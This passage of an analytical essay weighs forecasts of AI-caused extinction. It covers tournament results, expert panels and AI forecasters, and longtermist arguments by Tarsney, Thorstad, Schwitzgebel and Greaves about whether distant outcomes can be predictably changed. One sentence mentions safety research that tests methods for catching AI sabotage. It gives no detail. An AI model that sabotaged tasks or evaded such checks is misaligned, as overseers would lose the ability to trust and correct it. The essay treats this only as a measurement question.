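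The wording of a question can affect experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and asked others for the chance that it would happen within a given period, such as 25 years. The two forms should produce consistent answers, but the answers differed on every prediction question. The survey was about dates, not tiny probabilities, so it doesn't show how far the tournament's medians would fall. The institute could find out fairly cheaply by asking half of a new group of superforecasters for percentages and half for odds.

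### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025.

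| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would make the combined outcomes about 65 times more likely on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. That overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If the superforecasters were wrong only about that, the evidence against them may be closer to a factor of three or four.

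The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000 tonnes, but the machines removed about 10,000.

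Over all 38 questions, the tournament's superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. This weakens a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, said that if we trust either group it should be the superforecasters, because past research found that they do better than specialists.

Individual forecasters from either group easily beat educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and possibly a little more accurate than predicting no change. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change will score well on such questions until a disaster occurs, so a high score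 on them is not much evidence that a forecaster can predict disasters.

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions, and found no consistent difference in how likely the groups thought the various disasters were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. So far, there is no good evidence that better forecasters put the risk higher or lower than others do.

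Skill may still matter, because the institute could easily have missed a weak connection. The participants were all fairly good forecasters who did not differ much in skill, and only some of the 38 questions concerned AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

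Correcting any mistake the superforecasters made about AI progress would close only part of the gap between their forecasts and the experts'. When the organisers asked them to suppose that a very capable AI arrives by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to about 1%. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, which scores on mathematics tests can't resolve.

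### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues compared much longer-range forecasts with what happened. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

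Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Accuracy declined as the horizon lengthened, and it declined faster on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage.

The study shows that some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, and that knowledge of a subject sometimes helps. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Most borders don't move for decades, whereas within three years AI systems went well beyond what either group in the tournament had thought likely. Forecasts of AI will probably not hold up as well as forecasts of borders.

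### Detecting someone who exaggerates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor give a mathematical reason to distrust track records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster scores better. They therefore call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

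Let *ε* be the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will report, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events whose true probability is below *ε*, which make up a share *ε* of all events. On those events, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is about *ε*/4 under the logarithmic rule and *ε*²/3 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the advantage is *ε*²/4 and *ε*³/3, or 0.000025 and 0.00000033. The score on any single question varies far more than this, depending on whether the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of one score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). For that to be smaller than the advantage, *N* must be on the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or 10⁸, under the logarithmic rule and 1/*ε*⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier rule. They were estimating only orders of magnitude, and filling in the constants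 gives about two billion and two trillion questions.

These numbers are so large mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the forecasters answer different questions. The perfect forecaster may have bad luck with the questions, and it takes an enormous number of them for the luck to even out. In most tournaments, though, people answer the same questions. The two forecasters then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, so luck on those events doesn't affect the comparison.

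The calculation for shared questions is this report's own, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Take an event whose true probability *p* is below *ε*. If it happens, the cautious forecaster gains ln(*ε*/*p*) on the perfect one under the logarithmic rule. If it doesn't, the perfect forecaster gains ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)), which is very nearly *ε* − *p*. When *p* is spread evenly between 0 and *ε*, the perfect forecaster's average gain is about *ε*/4, and the variance of the gain is also about *ε*/4. After *N* such questions the expected lead is *Nε*/4, with a standard deviation of √(*Nε*/4). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so

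*N* = 1.645² × 4/*ε* ≈ 1,100.

Under the Brier rule the average gain is *ε*²/3 and its variance about *ε*³/3, which gives

*N* = 1.645² × 3/*ε* ≈ 800.

Only about five in a thousand of these events will happen, and one or two extra can erase the perfect forecaster's lead. Both results are based on a bell curve for the lead, which doesn't allow for this. Allowing for it raises the numbers to roughly 1,400 and 1,000.

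About a thousand shared questions would therefore be enough, instead of a hundred million or a trillion, but they would all have to concern unrelated events with true probabilities below 1%. A tournament would have to choose such events deliberately. If it picked questions evenly from the whole range of probabilities, only one in a hundred would be rare enough, and it would need 100,000 or more in total.

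The number of questions required rises as the risks get smaller. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 0.1% takes about ten times as many questions, and detecting one who never goes below one in a million takes about ten million or more. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could learn from a track record whether a forecaster who says one in a million should have said one in ten million. But the dispute in the tournament was over much larger probabilities. Suppose one person gives 3% and another 0.38% to each of 200 unrelated events. The first expects six to happen and the second fewer than one, so the results would usually show whose forecasts were closer.

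Forecasts of other rare events might help us judge forecasts of extinction. A tournament could ask about a major earthquake in a particular city this year, the sudden death of a head of government or the collapse of a large bank. Someone who habitually says 1% whenever an event seems barely possible would do badly on these questions, and that would be a good reason to expect the same habit to affect their estimate of extinction. An organiser could use the results to correct that estimate.

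But a forecaster can be wrong about extinction without any such habit. Someone may judge earthquakes and bank failures perfectly and still wrongly believe that a superintelligence would be easy, or impossible, to control. Only questions about AI can reveal such mistakes, and the four in the table revealed one that the superforecasters' good general record had not led anyone to expect.

### The expert panel in 2026

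The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Narayanan advises. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The questions covered a global catastrophe caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by then. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

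| Median expert forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts expected AI to account for about two thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Neither figure is a forecast of extinction, which would have to be less likely than global catastrophe.

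Asking for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress separates the speed of progress, which people can observe, from the risk at each speed, which they can't. An expert who puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and otherwise expects slow progress, should put the overall risk at 4%. By 2030 it should be clear whether either description fits, and the expert could then move to 2% or 10%, although AI may well end up somewhere in between. Observing the speed of progress would not test whether the 2% and 10% estimates were right. The estimates also don't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, since a world with slow progress may differ in other ways, such as having stronger governments.

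The panel also forecast much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, so their low estimates of extinction in 2022 did not come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Both groups think such a disaster, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. For the experts that implies a chance of about 31% by then, and people will be able to check such forecasts by seeing whether one happens. But a global catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as the smallest of these disasters, and forecasters on the panel disagreed about whether a few warning disasters would lead governments to act before one could happen.

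### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems have begun to compete with the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (summer 2026) describes them as leading chatbots with an added program that guides them through lengthy research. Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in America would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was between 5% and 10%.

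Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, but AI systems have also done well on questions that have resolved. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same questions, about fifty each season. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Alexander estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top professionals 36, and he expected the systems to catch up within about six months. In September an AI reportedly won a Metaculus Cup.

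These contests measure skill on the kind of question superforecasters are known for. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers call an AI a superforecaster if it matches the combined forecasts of a group of human experts. Metaculus compares the best AI systems with about ten professionals on around 100 questions. That is enough questions to detect a large difference in ordinary skill, but far too few to test probabilities below 1%.

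AI could make such a test practical. At $8 a forecast, 1,400 questions about rare events would cost about $11,000, whereas few human experts would answer that many. The questions would have to be about the future, because an AI may have read the answers to older ones during training. The organisers would also need to find over a thousand rare events that don't depend on one another.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project that Harford described, uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters. The systems can repeat their forecasts whenever there is news, which a panel of busy experts cannot do. But like the 241 language models that answered the AI Impacts question, they have probably learned from published estimates, so their low figure for a billion deaths by 2050 is not independent evidence about the risk. If they had been trained only on text written by the end of 2015, before the first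 AI Impacts survey, they might have given quite a different figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because these events depend heavily on chance. Alexander, who disagrees with them about a lot, has found no decisive answer to this prediction and thinks the next two years will test it. If AI systems do become much better forecasters than people, they may find evidence about extinction that people have missed, but they won't be able to find evidence that doesn't exist yet.

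Alexander himself found it hard to trust the machines. He asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between America and China to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres. His own movement is working for such a treaty. The machines gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for them, and added that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. The tournament's results support that claim for the speed of progress. But a treaty depends on what two governments will agree to, and superforecasters became known for forecasting questions about governments.

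## Whether anyone can predictably change the long-run outcome

Even a reliable forecast that America and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI would not show how much the treaty would lower the risk of extinction, or for how long. Some critics accept that the long-run future matters most but doubt that anyone can reliably improve it. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg calls this the intractability objection. He thinks it is correct but too weak, because someone who accepts it can still regard longtermism as a fine ideal that people merely cannot reach.

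The expected long-run benefit of an action that might prevent extinction is roughly

change in the probability of extinction × benefit per year of survival × expected years the benefit lasts.

The intractability objection concerns how much an action changes the probability of extinction and how long the benefit lasts. The probability itself limits how large that change can be, but the objection could be right even if the probability is 10%. Volcanologists, for example, can give a probability for a giant eruption at Yellowstone without knowing any way to prevent one. An action can also lower the risk of extinction this year and do almost nothing for the long run. Vasco Grilo, in the discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), says the easiest way to reduce the risk of extinction in one year is to postpone it to the next.

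### How long a difference lasts

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), argues that if the objection succeeds, it is because people know too little, not because they are powerless. Someone who knew the objective chance of every consequence of every action could write instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow them. Real people lack this knowledge, and Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts more than a century ahead.

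He built a model to see how much of the long-run benefit survives this ignorance. A philanthropist has $1 million and can spend it on public health in poor countries, which yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk. The expected benefit of reducing the risk is

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *t* runs from 0, which is a thousand years from now, until life becomes impossible. Here *p* is how much the money raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists at *t* = 0, and *v*(*t*) is how much better each later year is if one does. The rate *r* is the expected number of events per year that cancel the difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve and take its place. After either kind of event, the state of the world no longer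 depends on whether the money worked. The factor e^(−*rt*) is the probability that no such event has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for *p*. He assumed that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

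If humanity stays on Earth and each year contains six billion years of healthy life, as he assumes, the integral is very nearly 6 × 10⁹/*r*. Multiplying by *p* gives 0.00012/*r* years of healthy life. This exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if *r* is below 0.000000012, which means that cancelling events happen less than once every 83 million years on average.

The condition is much easier to meet if the population expands. In this version, people start to settle other stars at *t* = 0 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so within our galaxy *v*(*t*) is about 27.6*t*³. Since the integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴, the expected benefit is about 166*p*/*r*⁴. This exceeds that of public health if *r* is below 0.000135, or less than one cancelling event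 every 7,400 years. Because the benefit depends on the fourth power of *r*, it becomes ten thousand times larger if cancelling events are ten times rarer.

| Cancelling events | Benefit with a constant population (public health = 1) | Benefit with an expanding population (public health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
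| 1 in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With a constant population, the result depends on the ratio of *p* to *r*, so a higher *p* helps as much as a proportionally lower *r*. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a million dollars lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by one in a hundred million. If we use that for *p*, reducing the risk beats public health even with a cancelling event every 170 years. The threshold of 83 million years is therefore so demanding partly because Tarsney is cautious about what money can do.

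### Betting on a low rate

Nobody knows *r*, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose that the population will expand and that *r* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average rate is about 1 in 2,000, which fails the test. But at 1 in 100,000, reducing the risk is about 33,000 times as good as public health, so on average it is more than 16,000 times as good. The average is this high because a philanthropist who tries to reduce the risk gives up at most the benefit of public health if the rate is high, but could do far more good than that if the rate is low.

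Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of settling space below 1 in 1,000, or to put the chance of a rate of one event in a million years or lower, if space is settled, below 1 in 1,000. Together these figures give a one-in-a-million chance that both conditions hold. Reducing the risk would then do 47 million times as much good as public health, so this chance alone makes it 47 times as good in expectation. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running vast numbers of happy minds, the multiple rises to about 160 billion.

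The case then comes close to Pascal's mugging, because it rests on very unlikely outcomes. The money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, and most of the benefit comes in a kind of future that Tarsney gives at least a one-in-a-million chance, for a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the computers around stars might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case they add practically nothing. Tarsney finds that overconfident, but he accepts that his own figures are partly subjective and that people may reasonably refuse to let such tiny probabilities decide what they do. The probability would be nearer one in a hundred million for someone who thinks that a million dollars lowers the risk by one in ten million and that settling space and a very low *r* are each more likely than not.

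### Effects a billion years away

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that the expected effects of our actions a billion or more years from now should have no influence on what we do. A donation today can produce a trillion extra happy lives after a billion years only if, in every century until then, nothing undoes its effect or brings about the same result without it. If the chance of either happening is 50% per century, the chance that the donation still makes a difference after ten million centuries is one in a number with about three million digits.

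Schwitzgebel also tries much more generous figures. He assumes a 1% chance that humanity will be almost safe once it has survived the next 10,000 years, and then only a 1% chance every million years of losing the donation's effect. The chance that the effect lasts a billion years is still 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2.3 million, and we have to multiply this by the small chance that the donation mattered in the first place. He points out that a single vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an election with ten million voters, and he thinks the chance of deciding what happens in a billion years must be far smaller.

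Another version of his argument does not depend on such figures. If the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and the difference between two infinite totals is undefined, like the value of the Pasadena game. He also doubts that we can tell whether preventing extinction now would be good or bad for the world in a billion years.

His generous figures leave most of the longtermist's case intact. An effect with a 1% chance of being lost every million years lasts about 100 million years on average, and more than 99.99% of its expected benefit comes within the first billion years. A longtermist could ignore everything after that and make the same decisions. Schwitzgebel thinks effects stop deserving any weight at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but does not say when. Tarsney, too, sees some reason to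 be a longtermist over thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

When Schwitzgebel presented the argument at Oxford, some listeners answered that a careful person can guess about the distant future, discount the guess heavily for overconfidence, and act on what is left. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), he replies that it is better not to guess. He imagines a procedure only slightly more reliable than a horoscope that indicates one option will save trillions of lives. After a proper discount of 24 orders of magnitude, the expected gain is a trillionth of a life, which should almost never change a decision. But people who have worked to produce such a guess will probably give it more weight than that, so it adds error to their choices. This reply is persuasive if the discount should be that large. If nine orders of magnitude were enough, the expected gain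 would be a thousand lives, and the guess should not be ignored.

Longtermists also reply that extinction is unusually durable. A later government can repeal a law, and later reformers may win a right that earlier ones didn't, but no one can reverse extinction. Tarsney therefore expects *r* to be lower for preventing extinction than for improving institutions or values. Schwitzgebel concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect the billion-year future to be much worse as a result.

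However, this reply is incomplete. Extinction is permanent, but preventing it once makes a lasting difference only if humanity also survives later threats. If humanity avoids extinction from AI this century but a pandemic kills everyone in the next, avoiding extinction from AI will have gained humanity about a hundred years.

### When other catastrophes are still to come

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts with a simple model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *R*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*R* centuries of life, counting this one. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *fR*, so the expected gain is *fR* × 1/*R*, or *f* centuries.

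Halving this century's extinction risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 20% or 1% per century. At 20%, halving it raises the chance of surviving this century by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. At 1%, halving it raises the chance by only half a point, but survival is worth a hundred centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk adds just one century. If an action lowers the risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, the gain is smaller when the risk per century is higher. People who think extinction is likely therefore have less reason to expect vast benefits from preventing one catastrophe, which is the opposite of what most people in the debate assume.

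Other assumptions raise the value of reducing the risk, but not by enough to support the pessimist's argument. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century gains 4.5 times the value of the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century gains only five ninths of the present century's value if all centuries are worth the same.

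When an estimate gives only a single probability, readers can miss how much safety it assumes. Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) replies that for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century and stay there. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20% per century, about a hundred thousand times higher.

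Thorstad applies the same correction to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what protection against biological disasters would achieve. They assumed that $250 billion could cut the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1%, and that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years. In one version, this came to $18 to $50 per year of life. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 when Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per century and assumes that the money lowers biological risk only in this century. Good global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life.

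Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical numbers, but global health isn't always the better use of money. If each century has ten billion people and a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this century's danger is worth 50 billion lives. Spending a billion dollars to lower this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points would then be worth 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each, if we count a new life as equal to one saved. The estimated cost per life of biological protection is much higher mainly because Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect the money to reduce the risk by far less.

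### The chance of lasting safety

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best response is the time of perils hypothesis, according to which the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. In the simple model, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century. If the risk fell to 0.01% a century right after this one, the same cut would gain about 200 centuries. Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported. One participant in the discussion of Mathers's post adds that it is hard to reconcile with pessimism about AI, since a well-controlled superintelligence is one of the main things longtermists hope will bring lasting safety.

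The hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises Thorstad for treating the risk as a known constant. Nuclear war threatens people for as long as the weapons exist, but superintelligence may be dangerous mainly while it is arriving, or may be impossible to build. The essay gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% a century, and it otherwise stays the same, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about ten centuries, a hundred times as much as in the simple model. A commenter complains that both Thorstad and Schwitzgebel neglect this uncertainty about which model is right, and prefers Tarsney's paper because it accounts for that uncertainty.

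This is the best reply to the argument from continuing risk, and it is less open than Tarsney's calculation to the objection that it relies on tiny probabilities. But it depends on the 5% figure, which the essay calls a subjective judgement. When another reader asked why the figure should not be 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that 0.5% felt too low. At 0.5%, the gain would be about one century.

Thorstad has noticed that longtermists tend to answer his objections one at a time. In an interview quoted under Mathers's post, he says that they lower their estimate of value by eight orders of magnitude because he may be right about population, then by nine because he may be right about future risk, and each time say that the remaining value is still large enough. He doubts that enough would remain after all the reductions together. That depends on how high the original estimate was, which is usually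 the least certain number in the argument.

Longtermists have a stronger case with asteroids, because astronomers can estimate what a survey achieves. In a comment on the same post, the economist Philip Trammell argues that anyone with a dollar to give can spend it on asteroid monitoring, which Greaves and MacAskill expect to do more than twice as much good in the long term as the best global health charity does in the short term. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, grants that a longtermist cause is a reasonable choice for a philanthropist free to support any cause, but thinks few other decisions are like this. Another commenter points out that if AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades, an asteroid survey started now protects people only for those decades. A high probability of extinction from one cause therefore reduces the value of preventing extinction from another.

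### Counting only people who are alive now

Someone who rejects longtermism can still think preventing extinction is worth the money, because 8.3 billion people alive today would otherwise die. If a billion dollars lowered the probability of extinction by Greaves and MacAskill's 0.001 percentage points, it would save about 83,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. In 2021, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the best programmes could save a life for about $5,000 with malaria nets (quoted by Thorstad) or about $3,000 with vitamin A (reported by Tarsney). On these figures, reducing the risk of extinction costs two to four times as much per life. To match GiveWell's programmes, a billion dollars would have to lower the risk by 0.0024 to 0.004 percentage points.

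The comparison is rough. Greaves and MacAskill were writing about existential catastrophe, and if only half of such catastrophes killed everyone, the cost would double to $24,000. Malaria kills mostly small children, who lose more years of life than the average person would lose in an extinction. And if the catastrophe did not come until 2070, many people now alive would already have died of other causes.

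But the objections about duration hardly affect this calculation, because the benefit has to last only as long as people alive today would live. Even a 20% risk per century from other causes would reduce the benefit over the next forty years by less than a tenth. The calculation doesn't require predictions about the next billion years or the assumption that people will settle other stars.

Here, a higher probability of extinction also makes spending to reduce it better value, as most people expect. Suppose a billion dollars removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 10%, that is Greaves and MacAskill's 0.001 percentage points, and saving each life costs $12,000. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, saving each life costs about $317,000. In Thorstad's simple model, the benefit would be the same under both forecasts.

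How much risk the money removes remains uncertain, and the cost per life is inversely proportional to that amount. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He also cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose figures for the risk from biology range from 1.6 in a million to 2% a century.

| Assumed effect | Reduction in risk per $1 million | Cost per present life |
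|---|---|---|
| Todd | 1 in 10 million | $1,200 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100 million | $12,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest biological risk | 1 in 1.25 billion | $150,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest biological risk | 1 in 16 trillion | $1.9 billion |

The estimates concern different dangers, which may explain some of this spread. But none of the estimates comes from measuring what a grant achieved. Astronomers can count the large asteroids they have found and work out how much of the danger is left. AI safety researchers can report that a new method catches more sabotage in tests, but nobody knows how to convert that into a change in the probability of extinction.

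## Whether the objections also undermine near-term work

People who doubt that anyone can improve the long-run future often recommend malaria nets instead, because researchers have measured how many children's lives nets save. But a child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren, and nobody has measured how those descendants will affect the future. If ignorance of the far future is a good reason not to spend money on preventing extinction, it may be an equally good reason not to buy nets.

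An argument proves too much if its reasoning also leads to a conclusion that its proponents reject. Critics made this charge against Masrani, saying that his argument about infinitely many futures would rule out estimating how many guests will come to a Christmas party. The charge doesn't show which premise is wrong. Someone facing it must accept the unwelcome conclusion, find a relevant difference between the cases, or give up a premise.

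Sceptics about extinction forecasts face the charge that their objections also undermine near-term work. The charge takes two forms, one about events that have never happened and the other about consequences that nobody can foresee. An objection can withstand one form of the charge but not the other.

### Nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and new reactors

If an event that has never happened can't have a probability, then several near-term risks have none, and neither does extinction caused by AI. No two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other, nobody has shown that an engineered virus ever caused a pandemic, and a reactor of a new design has no record of accidents. A government that accepted the premise would have no probabilities to use when it decided how closely to watch laboratories or whether to license the reactor.

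Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by dividing it into parts. Suppose a proposed reactor would lose outside power once every 20 years, its first emergency generator would fail to start 1 time in 100, and its second would fail 1 time in 10 when the first had failed. The reactor would then lose all power about once in 20,000 years. Engineers can make this estimate before anyone has run the reactor because people have run plenty of generators. A sceptic who accepts it can no longer reject a forecast of extinction merely because extinction has no precedent. The sceptic can still object that there are no comparable records for Carlsmith's steps towards an AI catastrophe.

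Nuclear war is a harder case than the reactor because it depends on what a few leaders decide in a crisis. Analysts have near misses to study, but Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to war was between one in three and even was a judgement, much like Hubinger's 10%.

Masrani accepts probabilities that people can defend with data or a physical theory, so he can consistently accept probabilities about the party guests and probably the reactor. It is less clear that he can accept one for nuclear war, because there are no data on nuclear wars between countries. He also uses Popper's argument to deny that there can be a theory of society's long-term future, and that argument would also apply to international relations to the extent that they depend on new knowledge.

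In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg keeps nuclear war and pandemics on his list of causes because those problems already exist. But AI agents that break into other companies' computers also exist. Whether anyone will build a superintelligence is a separate question, but so is whether anyone will start a nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the reactor estimate and reject Hubinger's without contradicting themselves, because they claim only that estimates for AI are less reliable than others. But they have to apply the same standard elsewhere. If a government banned some experiments on viruses because of an equally weak estimate of the risk of an engineered pandemic, they would have to object to the ban too, or explain why that case is different.

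### What happens after a good deed

The philosopher James Lenman made the best-known argument about unforeseeable consequences in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He argued that consequentialists, who judge an act by its consequences, must count all of them, although we have almost no idea what most of them are. "Maximal Cluelessness" (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story from Passau, Germany. Johann Kühberger, the cathedral's music director, told his successor that he had once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler.

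Much smaller acts have lasting consequences too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they then delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' difference will almost certainly change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

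Greaves argues that such effects are unlikely to fade over time in the way some philosophers hoped, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act is more likely to grow with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out exactly. Suppose that helping the old lady has a known benefit of 10 units and a million independent later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit. These later effects will typically add up to a gain or loss of about 800 units, so helping has only about a 50.4% chance of turning out better than not helping.

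Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should trouble anyone. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. The later effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of helping, which is still 10.

Lenman rejects this step because it assumes that possibilities are equally likely whenever we have no evidence to tell them apart. That rule can give contradictory probabilities. If somebody takes a book from a shelf we can't see, the chance that it is red is 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that the rule needs limits but that nobody can do without it, since researchers who test medicines make similar assumptions before they collect data. Her reply is convincing in the case of the old lady,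 because each story about helping her is exactly matched by one about not helping her, whereas nothing makes ten colours a better division than two in the case of the book.

### Reasons on both sides

Malaria nets are a harder case because they involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reason to think that one option will have much better long-run effects, some reason to think that the other will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

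A child saved from malaria adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may later have children. But parents may have fewer children when fewer children die, so bed nets might make the population larger or smaller. It's also unclear whether a larger population would be good. It might speed up economic growth and new technology, or it might use up resources and make countries less stable. Foreign-funded nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. We can't assume that these considerations cancel out, because the evidence that the world has too many people is different from the evidence that it has too few.

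A simple example shows how little it takes for the unknown effects to outweigh the known one. Suppose that $4,500 spent on nets saves one child for certain, and that a long future for humanity would contain a quadrillion people, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use. Let *d* be the change that the nets make to the probability of that future. The total benefit, in lives, is

1 + 10¹⁵ × *d*.

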